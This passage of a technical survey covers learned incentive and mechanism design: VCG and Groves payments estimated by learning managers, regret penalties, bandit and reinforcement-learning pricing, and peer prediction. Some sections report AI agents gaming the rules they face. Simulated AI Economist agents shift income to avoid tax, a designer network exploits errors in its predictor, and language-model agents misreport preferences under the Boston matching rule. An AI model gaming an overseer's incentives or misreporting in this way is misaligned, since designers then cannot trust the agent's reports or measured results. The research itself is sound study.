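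Baumann and colleagues' best results also depended on the manager knowing the expected rewards exactly. When it estimated them from samples, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. The basic method requires access to the agents' internal parameters. The manager could instead fit a model to the agents' actions, but Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that agents may have a reason to conceal how they work.

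Four years later, *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the predicted step with a real one. The agents update their policies and play again, and the manager uses the new experience to work out how its payments affected the total through those updates. In one test, five agents are in a room, and an agent earns 10 by leaving. Nobody can leave unless two others pull a lever, and each agent who pulls it loses 1. The manager learned to pay the two lever-pullers just over 1 each and the other agents nothing, which brought the score close to the best possible.

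In this kind of test, a manager trained by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, because the effect of its payments appeared in later episodes. Akatsuka and colleagues' manager may have avoided this problem because the factories saw its rates before they ordered.

The learned payment of just over 1 is slightly more than the lever-puller's cost, which is the smallest payment that can influence an agent whose cost the manager knows. If the cost were private, the agent would gain by acting as though it were higher. In the two-agent version, a Groves payment would be the 10 that the other agent earns by leaving, and the lever-puller could not raise it by exaggerating its cost.

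Yang and colleagues give three reasons for setting truthfulness aside. First, in some problems everyone knows the payoffs, so agents have no private preferences to report. Second, an agent's preferences are just its reward function, which changes whenever the manager changes the incentives. Third, they use simulations to study how behaviour develops, not to find equilibria. The first reason holds for the lever game but not for their tax experiment, where the manager does not know the agents' skills or utility functions. The second is weaker when the manager only adds a payment to a raw reward, because the raw reward stays the same and can serve as the valuation in the Groves formula.

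In both methods the manager keeps changing its payments while the agents learn. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) instead held the manager's rule fixed while a group of new participants learned to respond to it. The manager then updated its rule and started again with another group. Because no participant could influence a rule it would face later, the method meets one condition of the Groves proof, which is that the manager commits to its rule.

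The test was a game in which four participants contribute to a common fund, the fund grows by 60%, and the manager divides the result. The learned division led to higher total returns than equal or proportional division, both for artificial learners and, in an experiment with 236 groups, for people. The experiment did not test whether participants could gain by misrepresenting themselves, and a fixed rule can still reward misrepresentation.

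### Agents that learned to avoid tax

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), the best-known early system of this kind, shows that a manager can raise its objective while agents game its rules. Its manager was trained to set income taxes in a simulated economy where agents gather materials, trade and build houses. The manager sees each agent's income but not its skill, and it shares the revenue equally. One of its objectives is productivity multiplied by equality of income. On this measure, it beat the strongest baseline, a tax formula from economic theory, by 16%.

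The agents learned to lower their tax by alternating between high and low incomes. The later version by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), also titled *The AI Economist*, reports that high earners did the same by moving work from one tax year to another. They did not do this under the US federal schedule.

The learned schedule had lower rates on some higher brackets, which made uneven earnings worthwhile. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 of a year's income and 20% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 in each of two years pays 100 in total, while one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 50 + 20 = 70. If the two rates are swapped, as in a progressive tax, the steady earner pays 40 and the uneven earner pays 70.

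Agents in this economy don't send reports, but their income serves as one because the manager uses it to decide what each agent owes. The agents adjusted their income to pay less tax. The 2021 version still improved the product of productivity and equality by 12% over the theoretical formula in its main four-agent setting. The manager had learned a tax that works well despite avoidance, but agents still had a reason to avoid it.

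Yang and colleagues' manager also learned a shortcut in a version of this economy. Taxes raise equality at once but take time to affect work. In one run, the manager taxed skilled agents so heavily that incomes were almost equal after 1,300 episodes, and its objective reached an early peak. Productivity then collapsed and recovered only after the manager changed its tax rates.

Managers built on language models have so far been given similar objectives. In *LLM Economist* by Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), a language model proposes tax schedules for up to 100 simulated workers, each played by the same model with a different persona. Its schedule raised social welfare by 93% compared with US rates, while a schedule found by direct search raised it by 114%. In this setting, a worker's utility falls when the worker judges itself dissatisfied with the tax, and the manager sees a summary of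 these utilities. A worker might therefore be able to shift the schedule by exaggerating its dissatisfaction, but Karten and colleagues judged the schedules by welfare and did not test for this.

### Putting truthfulness into the objective

If A, B and C always report honestly during training, picking the schedule with the higher total gives 5 with or without the Clarke charge. A manager trained to maximise only the total is therefore not rewarded for adopting the charge, although B could gain by lying if there were no charge.

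The designer can add that gain to the objective. Let $W$ be the total value of the outcome when everyone is honest, and let $g_i$ be the most that agent $i$ could gain by misreporting while the others stay honest. The manager then maximises the expected value of

$$W - \lambda \sum_i g_i,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without payments, B could gain 3 and C could gain 1 by exaggerating its value for Y, so the score is $5 - 4\lambda$. Under the Clarke rule it stays at 5.

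Researchers first applied this idea to auctions. RegretNet (Dütting and colleagues, 2019) uses one neural network to choose the winner and another to set the payments, and is trained for high revenue with little gain from misreporting. (Auction researchers call this gain "regret", but it differs from the regret of a no-regret learner.) In a recent implementation, *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) set the regret tolerance at 0.0001. The payment was always a fraction of the bid, so no winner could pay more than it had offered.

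*Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) extends the approach to agents that act over many steps. Each agent reports its type, such as a driver's destination, and the manager recommends a policy to everyone. An agent could lie about its type and then ignore the recommendation, so the penalty covers the most it could gain by doing both. A second penalty covers the gain from refusing to take part. The method uses no payments, and Guresti and colleagues accept that it therefore generally cannot reach the best total while removing every reason to lie.

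Guresti and colleagues compared their managers with the same learning methods without the penalties. In repeated games of Chicken and Stag Hunt, the penalties tended to lower the total reward somewhat but reduced the gain from lying and disobeying. In Chicken, that gain was several times larger without the penalties. In a lane-changing game with 15 or 30 drivers, most of the managers with penalties also achieved higher total reward. They suggest that searching for profitable deviations exposed the manager to situations it would otherwise have missed.

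Even if the remaining gains from lying are small, this training makes honesty only an approximate Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, not a dominant strategy. The penalty also depends on how well the search finds profitable lies. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) warns that a search that misses the best lie makes a rule look more truthful than it is, and that a thorough search can take hundreds of hours, far longer than the training. Checking a finished manager for profitable lies is a separate problem.

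### Influence without truthfulness

Payments can raise the total reward as long as they move the agents in the right direction, but truthfulness requires that no agent could gain by misreporting, even in ways that the training agents never tried. An experiment with naive learners can therefore show that a manager influences them, but a higher total reward is not evidence that they would report honestly. In the tax experiments, total welfare rose while agents were avoiding tax.

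The influence may not carry over to other agents. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, trained a network to design incentives for many different games and used a second network to predict the players' responses. In one task, the designer taxes players for their choice of machine so that the last machine finishes sooner. The taxes cut the finishing time by 0.339 on average when the second network predicted the response, but by only 0.096 when an exact solver calculated the same type of equilibrium. In a contract-design task, the gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the designer was exploiting errors in the predictions. A manager trained with naive learners could likewise depend on their particular weaknesses.

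Formal guarantees from 2026 also concern welfare and rest on assumptions about how agents respond. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, studies a manager that first estimates suitable transfers and then uses them, while the agent is also learning. Average welfare approaches the best possible if the agent learns well enough and both explore enough, but this does not imply that the agent is honest. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) assumes that the agents play an equilibrium of the current game in every round, which rules out an agent that accepts a loss now to improve its later incentives.

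Naive learners are also becoming less representative of the agents a manager might face. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) gave language-model agents full information about everyone's preferences under the Boston mechanism, a matching rule that participants can manipulate. Agents that misreported their preferences got better partners and left others worse off. Misreporting often backfired under a more complicated rule, but a manager cannot count on its agents being confused.

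## Estimating values from the rewards agents report

A learned manager can use the Groves formula instead of searching for payments, and learn only the formula's inputs, which are each agent's values for the possible outcomes. In the methods below, agents report on the rewards they receive, truthfully or not, and the manager estimates the values from these reports. The problem is harder for a manager that sees only actions. The estimates are never exact, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how much an agent can gain from the errors.

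### What an estimation error costs

The manager uses the other agents' values twice, once to choose the outcome and once to pay agent $i$. Write $Q(d)$ for the others' total value of outcome $d$ when the manager chooses, and $P(d)$ for the total when it pays. Suppose the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at any outcome. Suppose also that when agent $i$ is honest, the manager chooses an outcome $\hat d$ for which $v_i + Q$ is within $\delta$ of the highest possible. If a lie would lead to outcome $d'$ instead, then

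$$\begin{aligned} v_i(\hat d) + P(\hat d) &\geq v_i(\hat d) + Q(\hat d) - \varepsilon \\ &\geq v_i(d') + Q(d') - \delta - \varepsilon \\ &\geq v_i(d') + P(d') - \delta - 2\varepsilon. \end{aligned}$$

The left side is what agent $i$ gets from honesty, apart from the term $h_i$, and $v_i(d') + P(d')$ is what it gets from lying. Lying therefore gains the agent at most $\delta + 2\varepsilon$. The argument works only if agent $i$'s reports cannot change $P$, $Q$ or $h_i$.

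It does not require $P$ or $Q$ to be right. Suppose the manager believes Y is worth 2 to B and C together, when it is really worth 4, and uses 2 both to choose and to charge. If A values X at 3, it gets X, pays 2 and keeps 1. The group loses 1, because Y was the better schedule, but A cannot gain by lying. Now suppose the manager chooses with the correct figure of 4 but still charges with 2. If A reports honestly, it gets Y and ends with nothing, but if it reports 5, it gets X for 2 and keeps 1. A manager that uses the same estimate of the others' values to choose and to charge therefore gives A no reason to lie, but it needs an accurate estimate to be sure of choosing the better schedule.

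The manager's estimate of the agent's own value does have to be accurate, because an error there can make the choice worse, which increases $\delta$. For example, the badly trained manager counted X as worth 2 less to A than A reported. It chose Y, which fell short of the best total by 1, the same amount A gained by reporting 7.

### Repairing a rule that misses the best outcome

The same problem arises without learning when the best outcome is too hard to compute. In an auction where bidders want bundles of items, finding the best allocation can take so long that the auctioneer has to use a quick approximation. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen proved in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that under VCG prices, essentially every reasonable approximation gives some bidder a reason to lie.

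They proposed letting agents appeal. Along with its valuation, each agent may suggest other reports for the manager to try, and the manager keeps whichever result has the highest total value under the reported valuations. In the example, A would report 5 and suggest that the manager also run its rule with 7. That run produces X, which beats Y by 5 to 4 on the reported values, so A gets X without lying.

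The manager can also search a smaller set of outcomes exactly. Suppose the machine could run on a million schedules and the manager compares only a thousand of them. If the manager fixes the thousand before seeing any reports and always finds the best one among them, $\delta$ is zero within that set and honesty is a dominant strategy. If the set depended on the reports, an agent could exaggerate to get its favourite schedule onto the list. The group loses the extra value that a better schedule outside the set would have brought.

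A third option is to keep the error and include it in the prices. The manager treats its undervaluation of X as a fixed cost of 2 for running X. A must then pay 6 for X, the 4 that B and C would lose plus the cost of 2. X is worth only 5 to A, so A has no reason to exaggerate, and Y runs. Without B, the manager would choose X, for a total of 3 after the fixed cost. A and C get only 1 from Y, so B pays the difference of 2. B keeps 1, C pays nothing, and nobody can gain by lying. The group still loses 1 compared with running X.

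This rule is an affine maximiser, a generalised VCG mechanism that may give each agent a weight and each outcome a fixed bonus or penalty. *Automated Mechanism Design*, a survey of computer-designed mechanisms by Curry, Fan and colleagues, explains that designers can adjust these parameters freely without losing truthfulness. It also cites Roberts' theorem, which holds that if there are at least three outcomes and agents may have any value for any outcome, every rule that makes honesty dominant is an affine maximiser. In most real problems the possible values are more limited. For example, a bidder in an auction usually doesn't care which rival wins an item. Other truthful rules may then exist, and a designer who considers only affine maximisers may miss a better one.

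Menus are another way to guarantee truthfulness in advance. A menu lists outcomes with prices that the agent's own report cannot change, and the manager picks the entry that is best for the agent according to its report. Under the Clarke charge, A's menu is X for 4 or Y for nothing. For a single agent, a learned menu is truthful whatever the prices are. With several agents, the manager also has to pick the same outcome from every menu. If A's menu offered X for 3 and A valued X at 3.5, the manager would pick X for A but might pick Y for B and C.

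RegretNet and similar learned auctions avoid these restrictions and may raise more revenue, but they only penalise gains from lying, so agents can still gain by lying if training is poor. With an affine maximiser or a set of compatible menus, poor training makes the outcome worse but does not give agents a reason to lie.

Shao, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement*, use fines instead. In their simulated energy market, the manager reaches at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best total and fines any agent it catches bidding too far from its true value. They state that a lie gains at most $(1-\alpha)C$, where $C$ is an upper bound on any single agent's contribution to the total. If the manager detects a lie with probability $\rho$, the fine must exceed $(1-\alpha)C/\rho$ to deter lying.

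That limit is too low in general. Suppose the example has twenty more agents who each get 1 from either schedule, so that X is worth 25 and Y is worth 24. If the manager picks Y whenever Y reaches 96% of X's total, an honest A gets Y, while an A that reports 7 gets X, pays 4 and gains 1. No agent contributes more than 5, so the formula gives a limit of about 0.2. The bound derived above gives $\delta = 1$, which is 4% of the whole total rather than of one agent's share. If the manager caught four lies in five, the fine would have to exceed 1.25, not 0.25. The scheme also requires the manager to tell when a bid differs from the agent's true value, but the manager usually doesn't know that value.

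### How VCG-Learn works

The rules so far assume that agents know their values. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn how much they value an outcome only by experiencing it. In one example, a computing provider's customers do not know in advance what a given level of service will earn them. In each round the manager picks an outcome and sets charges. Each agent then receives a noisy reward and reports it, possibly falsely. The average rewards stay fixed over time.

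Their algorithm, VCG-Learn, repeats a cycle with two phases:

1. **Exploration.** The manager gives every agent every possible allocation at least once, charges nothing, and records the reported rewards. Let $K$ be the number of rounds this takes. For two schedules that affect everyone, $K$ is 2.
2. **Use.** For the next $\frac{5}{6}K\sqrt{q}$ rounds, rounded down, where $q$ is the number of the cycle, the manager picks the outcome that looks best and charges each agent an estimated Clarke charge.

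Because the second phase grows, exploration takes up a smaller share of the rounds over time. With two schedules, it accounts for about 17% of the first thousand rounds and 2% of the first million.

To choose an outcome, the manager averages the reported rewards, adds a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as reports accumulate, and picks the outcome with the highest total. It charges each agent its estimate of the best the others could have without that agent, minus its estimate of what they get now. The designer decides which side bears the uncertainty. Suppose the manager's estimates for A, B and C are correct, with a margin of 0.25 on each agent's value for each schedule. Prices that favour the agents use the low estimate for what the others could have had ($2.75 + 0.75 = 3.5$) and the high estimate for what they get from X ($0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$), so A pays $3.5 - 0.5 = 3$. Prices that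 favour the manager use the high estimate for the first and the low estimate for the second, so A pays $4.5 - (-0.5) = 5$, the whole value of X.

The algorithm has two variants. In ETC ("explore then commit"), the manager learns only from the exploration rounds. In OPT ("optimistic"), it learns from every round. The table gives the guarantees over $T$ rounds for $n$ agents, leaving out constants and logarithms. $S$ is the number of different allocations an agent can receive, and $V$ is the highest possible total value in a round.

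| Quantity | ETC | OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Most an agent can gain by lying | $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $nK^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Most an honest agent can lose by taking part, with prices that favour agents | $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $S^{1/2}T^{1/2}$ |
| Total value lost compared with VCG | $nK^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $nS^{1/2}T^{1/2} + VK^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |

The limits in the first two rows apply to average gains and losses. Prices that favour the manager multiply the limit in the second row by $n$. In both variants, the gain from lying grows more slowly than $T$, so the average gain per round tends to zero.

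The gain from lying in ETC does not grow with the number of agents, which fits the bound of $\delta + 2\varepsilon$. The manager has the same number of usable reports on every allocation, so the margins are the same at every outcome. Switching between the two kinds of price therefore only shifts each charge by a constant, which gives agents no reason to lie. The remaining gain comes from the manager's error about the agent's own value. An agent that already knows its value can remove that error by submitting a bid once, before the first round. Kandasamy and colleagues prove that under ETC such an agent cannot gain by lying.

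### What the rates mean in practice

Dividing $T^{2/3}$ by $T$ gives an average gain of $T^{-1/3}$ per round. Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million, on a scale where no outcome is worth more than 1 to an agent.

The exact limit for ETC, however, multiplies the rate by $10\sigma\sqrt{\log(ST)}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards and is at most 0.5 for rewards between 0 and 1. With two schedules and the highest noise, the limit after 1,000 rounds is 1.7 per round, which guarantees nothing because no outcome is worth that much. The limit falls to 0.24 after a million rounds and to 0.01 only after about 30 billion. The true gain may be much smaller, but the theorem does not show that.

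The exponent of 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. If the manager explores for $m$ rounds, it loses value of order $m$ and is left with errors of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. Those errors lead to a further loss of roughly $T/\sqrt{m}$ over the remaining rounds. The two losses are equal when $m$ is about $T^{2/3}$.

No algorithm can improve on this exponent, even if every agent is honest. Kandasamy and colleagues compare the total value, the agents' payoffs and the manager's payoff with what VCG would give if all the values were known. They multiply the shortfall in total value by $n$ and prove that, for any algorithm, the largest of the three shortfalls is at least $\frac{1}{50}(n-1)^{4/3}T^{2/3}$ on some problems.

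The manager has to keep running Y even after it is confident that X is better, because A's charge is what Y would have been worth to B and C. If it only had to find the best schedule for A, B and C, it could stop trying Y at that point. It could charge more to avoid a shortfall in its own payoff, but the agents would then lose more.

In a simulation with ten agents competing for one item over 3,000 rounds, OPT came closer to the VCG result than ETC did on every measure shown, because it used all the data. The simulation did not test whether agents could gain by misreporting.

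### Why exploration stays apart from pricing

OPT uses data better than ETC but has a weaker guarantee of honesty. In ETC, the exploration schedule is fixed, so an agent's reports cannot affect which outcomes the others experience during exploration. In OPT, B can make Y run more often by exaggerating its value for Y. A and C then experience Y more and X less, which changes the data used to estimate their values, and those estimates determine B's charge.

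Kandasamy and colleagues therefore prove the OPT guarantee only when the other agents' reports are stationary, meaning that each report comes from a distribution that depends only on the allocation. Honest agents satisfy this, and so do agents that always exaggerate in the same way. The guarantee does not cover the case where C reports high rewards the first few times it experiences X and low ones afterwards. The manager's average for C then depends on how often X has run, which B can influence.

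Earlier work on truthful bandits found a similar need for separation. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. In the advertising version, a website fills one slot each round. Each advertiser knows what a click is worth to it and bids once at the start, but nobody knows how often people will click each advertisement. The website sees the clicks, so advertisers can lie only about the value of a click.

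Moshe Babaioff, Yogeshwer Sharma and Aleksandrs Slivkins showed in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* that deterministic truthful rules must essentially separate exploration from use. A truthful price depends on how many clicks the advertiser would have received with a lower bid. If a lower bid would have changed which advertisements the website tried early on, it would also have changed what the website learned and chose later, and the website has no record of the clicks that would have followed. The website avoids this problem if bids do not affect the early trials.

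The separation makes the loss in total value grow at the rate $T^{2/3}$, whereas ordinary bandit algorithms achieve $\sqrt{T}$. Nikhil Devanur and Sham Kakade proved a similar lower bound for the website's revenue. Babaioff, Slivkins and Robert Kleinberg later recovered the $\sqrt{T}$ rate for total value with a rule that occasionally lowers a bid at random and so observes what a lower bid would have brought. Under this rule, honesty is best on average but not for every random draw. Their result doesn't contradict the lower bound of Kandasamy and colleagues, which also counts the agents' and the manager's payoffs and applies when only the agents see their rewards.

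### Learning the dynamic price

When today's decision affects tomorrow's rewards, the manager has to estimate the dynamic VCG price. To charge A, it needs the value of the policy that would be best for the others without A, but it never carries out that policy. Standard reinforcement learning gathers data mainly about policies that look good for the whole group, so it may learn little about the policy that leaves A out.

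Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, solve this with a separate exploration phase. For about $T^{2/3}$ of the $T$ episodes, the manager goes wherever its model of the environment is most uncertain. It records the reported rewards but doesn't use them to decide where to go, so an agent cannot steer the exploration by lying. The manager then plans the best policy for the whole group, and for the group without each agent in turn, and charges each agent the difference.

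The losses again grow at the rate $T^{2/3}$, and a matching lower bound shows that this exponent is the best possible. The upper bounds on the losses also grow with the cube of the number of steps in an episode, so longer episodes need far more data. The method assumes that rewards and changes of state are linear functions of features that the manager knows.

The honesty guarantee covers a narrower set of lies than the one for ETC. Lyu and colleagues model a dishonest agent as one that replaces its reward function with a false one and reports from it throughout. For example, the agent may always report X as worth 2 less than it is. The model leaves out agents that lie only at the start or change their reports when their charges change.

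A manager may instead have only a record of past episodes and no chance to explore. In *Pessimism meets VCG*, Lyu and colleagues estimate the dynamic price from such a record. With $K$ recorded episodes, the possible gain from lying shrinks at the rate $K^{-1/3}$, as long as the record covers the relevant policies and the manager's function approximator can represent their values. If the machine had always run X, the record would contain nothing about the value of Y to B and C, so the manager could not estimate what A should pay, even with more episodes of the same kind.

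As in VCG-Learn, the designer can decide who bears the uncertainty. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the manager should bear it when allocating public goods, and that a company seeking profit would rather place it on the agents. They again assume that a dishonest agent reports from one fixed false reward function. The manager cannot adapt to the agents while it collects the data, but the data may already contain their lies.

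Both methods divide time into episodes that restart from the same state. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) removes the restarts. A bidder's lie can then do more damage, because it can push the market into a bad state that the manager may need many rounds to leave.

Their manager changes its policy and prices only occasionally. After each change, it waits for the market to settle and charges nothing in the meantime. It also takes every action in every state with a small probability, so it keeps learning about policies it does not use. This permanent exploration reduces the value obtained in each round, though the designer can make the loss as small as desired.

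Reports from every round affect later prices, so this method has the same weakness as OPT. Leon and Etesami prove that a bidder's average gain from lying disappears in the long run only if the other bidders' reports are stationary. They also assume that every action can lead from any state to any other in one step. A simple queue violates this assumption, because ten waiting tasks cannot all disappear at once.

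### Learning from comparisons

People may find it easier to say which of two outcomes they prefer than to put a number on either. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) builds VCG payments from these comparisons. Its application is an electricity network whose operator asks households to shift their heating or cooling and needs to know how much discomfort this causes.

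The manager asks each agent $K$ questions, chosen to be as informative as possible. It fits a cost function for each agent using only that agent's answers, then calculates the VCG outcome and payments from the fitted functions. It uses the same estimates to choose the outcome and set the payments, so $\varepsilon$ is zero, and an agent can gain no more than the error in the estimate of its own costs. Landolt and colleagues prove that with high probability this error shrinks like $d/\sqrt{K}$, where $d$ is the number of features in the cost function, so asking four times as many questions halves the possible gain. Comparisons reveal only cost differences between outcomes, but these are enough because adding a constant to all of an agent's costs would not change the choice.

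In a simulation with 1,000 questions, an agent answered as if its cost parameters were 0.2 higher than they were. Under a rule that paid agents their estimated costs, this raised its payoff by up to 0.22. Under VCG, the same bias raised its payoff by at most 0.01, and none of the four biases tested raised it by more than 0.03.

For repeated decisions, the manager alternates between asking questions and using the answers, on the same timetable as VCG-Learn, and the total gain from lying again grows at the rate $T^{2/3}$. The manager pays agents a fixed amount for answering, whatever they say. Under the theorem, a dishonest agent may answer in any way, including with strategies that change over time, which is a broader range of lies than in the reinforcement learning work.

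The restriction is instead on honest agents, who must answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one outcome rises smoothly with the difference in value. If B values Y at 3 more than X, it should choose Y about 95% of the time, while C, with a difference of 1, should choose it about 73% of the time. The manager infers how strong an agent's preference is from how often its answers vary, and Landolt and colleagues assume that the manager already knows how noisy each agent is.

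This assumption may fit a program poorly. Suppose C always gives the correct answer and so always chooses Y. The manager will estimate C's value for Y at the highest number it allows, say 5, although the true value is 1. If it estimates A's and B's values correctly, Y wins by 8 to 5. C pays $5 - 3 = 2$ for a schedule worth 1 and ends with −1. C would have done better by deliberately giving some wrong answers, because X would then have run and C would have paid nothing.

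### Making honesty better by a margin

All of these methods allow some gain from lying and then try to shrink it. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) instead sets payments high enough that honesty remains better even when the estimates are somewhat wrong. It considers agents that report what they observe, such as the content of an image. It uses peer prediction rather than Groves payments, rewarding an agent according to how its report compares with another agent's.

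In the example, two agents look at the same image of a cat or a tiger, with both animals equally likely. Looking costs an agent 0.1. Each agent identifies the animal correctly 90% of the time, so two honest agents agree 82% of the time. The cheapest suitable rule pays each agent 5/32 when they agree and charges each 5/32 when they disagree. An honest agent then earns 0.1 on average, equal to the cost of looking.

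If the agents are actually right only 80% of the time, they earn about 0.056 and no longer have a reason to look. Raising the payment and the charge to 1 keeps honesty the best strategy for any accuracy above about 66%. But this costs the manager 0.64 per agent instead of 0.1 when the agents are right 90% of the time.

At first, the manager does not know how often the agents agree. In a short first phase, it gets the true labels from elsewhere and pays agents for matching them. It then estimates the pattern of agreement from all past reports and adds a safety margin to the payments to cover the remaining error. It repeats this at intervals that double in length, and the margin shrinks as the estimates improve.

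Han and colleagues prove that honesty remains an equilibrium throughout with high probability, while the total paid above the agents' costs grows like $N\sqrt{T}$ for $N$ agents. The rate is better than $T^{2/3}$ partly because every round produces a new report from every agent, so this manager does not have to choose a worse outcome to learn.

A Groves payment has no such margin, so multiplying it would still leave B's reports of 3, 1 and 0 for Y tied. To break the tie, the manager would have to add another payment, such as the score Zhou and colleagues used.

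Han and colleagues' method also depends on the assumption that agents are myopic. The manager sets later payments from earlier reports, and it has to pay more for agreement when agents seem to agree less often. Suppose one agent sometimes reports at random, so that agreement appears to fall from 82% to 68%. Even without a safety margin, the payment for agreement would rise from 0.16 to 0.28. The agent could then return to honest work and earn about 0.18 per image for effort that costs it 0.1.

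## Setting payments when only actions are observed

In many settings agents send no reports and the manager cannot see their rewards, so it must infer what they want from their actions. Payments help, because an agent's response to a payment shows how much reward it will give up for the money. For example, if B alone chooses the schedule and switches from Y to X only when the manager pays more than 3 for X, then Y is worth 3 more to B than X. A manager that runs enough tests like this can learn everything that determines the agents' behaviour. But a Groves payment also depends on how much one agent's action lowers another's reward, and that loss may not affect anyone's behaviour.

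### Learning preferences by paying agents

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a manager that starts with no knowledge of the agents' preferences. In each round, the manager sets a payment for each action an agent can take and then observes what the agents do. Earlier work often assumed that agents already play an equilibrium, but these agents can use any no-regret learning method and may not know their own rewards at the start.

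The manager can test how strongly B prefers Y by raising the payment for X until B switches, but it needs to account for earlier payments, because a no-regret learner responds to the whole history of its rewards. If the manager pays B well for X for a thousand rounds and then stops, B may keep choosing X for many more rounds, although Y is now better. A manager that looked only at the current payments would wrongly conclude that B prefers X.

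Zhang and colleagues solve this by setting up a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The agent tries to make the sum of its raw reward and its payment as high as possible, and the manager tries to keep that sum low. Raw rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each payment lies between 0 and 2, and the payments must average 1 across the agent's actions. Write $u(a)$ for the raw reward from action $a$ minus the agent's average raw reward over all its actions. The manager's best payments are then

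$$p(a) = 1 - u(a),$$

which make every action equally good for the agent. With any other payments that average 1, some action would be worth more than the rest, and the agent could take it.

The manager can find these payments without knowing $u$. After each round it lowers the payments for the actions the agent took and raises the others to keep the average at 1. When two no-regret learners play a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium, so the manager's average payments approach $1 - u(a)$. Negating these averages gives the agent's preferences.

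To apply this to B, we divide its values by 5, so that X is worth 0 and Y is worth 0.6. Both payments start at 1, and B chooses Y. The manager lowers the payment for Y and raises the payment for X. Once the payment for Y falls below 0.7 and the payment for X rises above 1.3, X becomes the better choice, B gradually switches, and the manager's adjustments reverse. In the long run, the payments average 0.7 for Y and 1.3 for X. The difference of 0.6, multiplied by 5, is B's preference of 3 for Y.

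If a single agent has $m$ actions and its regret after $T$ rounds is at most $C\sqrt{T}$, the method needs on the order of $(m^3 + C^2m^2)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to estimate the agent's preferences to within $\varepsilon$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds.

With several agents, the manager also sends signals. In the three-switch example, all the switches must agree for the machine to run. To learn A's preferences when the other two choose X, the manager signals X to B and C and pays them 2, more than any raw reward, for following the signal. At the same time, it runs the single-agent method on A and sends A a special signal that means it is testing A's preferences. Each agent must have low regret for each signal separately, so that its experience under other signals does not distort the test. The manager repeats this for each agent and each combination of the others'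 actions, which makes 12 runs for three switches.

The number of rounds grows quickly with the size of the game. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is at most a polynomial in the number of joint actions $M$, divided by $\varepsilon^2$, and that any method needs at least $nM$ rounds for $n$ agents, ignoring constants and logarithms. The manager must learn a value for every agent and joint action, and each round reveals only a little information. For ten agents with five actions each, $nM$ is almost 100 million. The total payment is also large, because it must grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

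Once the manager knows the agents' preferences, it can steer them to an outcome it chooses. For example, if a team reward has left the three agents stuck on Y, the manager can move them by signalling X to all three. It pays 10 on the original scale to any agent that chooses X while another ignores its signal, which is more than the agent could gain by choosing Y. When all three choose X, the manager pays each only a small margin to cover errors in its estimates. Zhang and colleagues prove that the manager's average result, after payments, comes within order $T^{-1/4}$ of the best it can guarantee against no-regret learners.

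The manager can use this method to reach an outcome, but needs another way to choose which one. Zhang and colleagues assume that the manager has its own objective and knows the value of that objective for every joint action. If the objective is the agents' total reward, the manager has to know that total, which it may not be able to infer from the agents' behaviour.

### Harm that does not affect behaviour

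An agent chooses by comparing the rewards of its own actions, so adding an amount that depends only on what the others do does not change its choice. Zhang and colleagues can therefore recover agent $i$'s utility only up to an unknown term $W_i(a_{-i})$, where $a_{-i}$ is the others' actions. They consider this sufficient for most practical purposes, because the unknown term does not change the equilibria.

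The term does matter for a Groves payment. If the manager's estimate for each agent $j$ is $U_j(a) + W_j(a_{-j})$, then the sum it uses to pay agent $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} U_j(a) + \sum_{j \neq i} W_j(a_{-j}).$$

If agent $i$ could not affect the second sum, the sum could serve as $h_i$ in the Groves formula and would be harmless. But $a_{-j}$ includes agent $i$'s action, so the unknown term in $j$'s utility can contain exactly the effect for which the manager should charge $i$.

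For example, suppose A can run an extra task worth 6 to A. B chooses between two settings, L and R, and prefers L by 1 whatever A does. The task reduces B's payoff by either 10 or 0.

| A's action | B's reward from L | B's reward from R |
|---|---|---|
| A does not run the task | 11 | 10 |
| A runs the task and it is harmful | 1 | 0 |
| A runs the task and it is harmless | 11 | 10 |

B chooses L in every case and would need a payment of more than 1 to switch to R. The manager cannot learn whether the task is harmful by changing the payments for L and R. Yet the correct charge for running the task is 10 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise.

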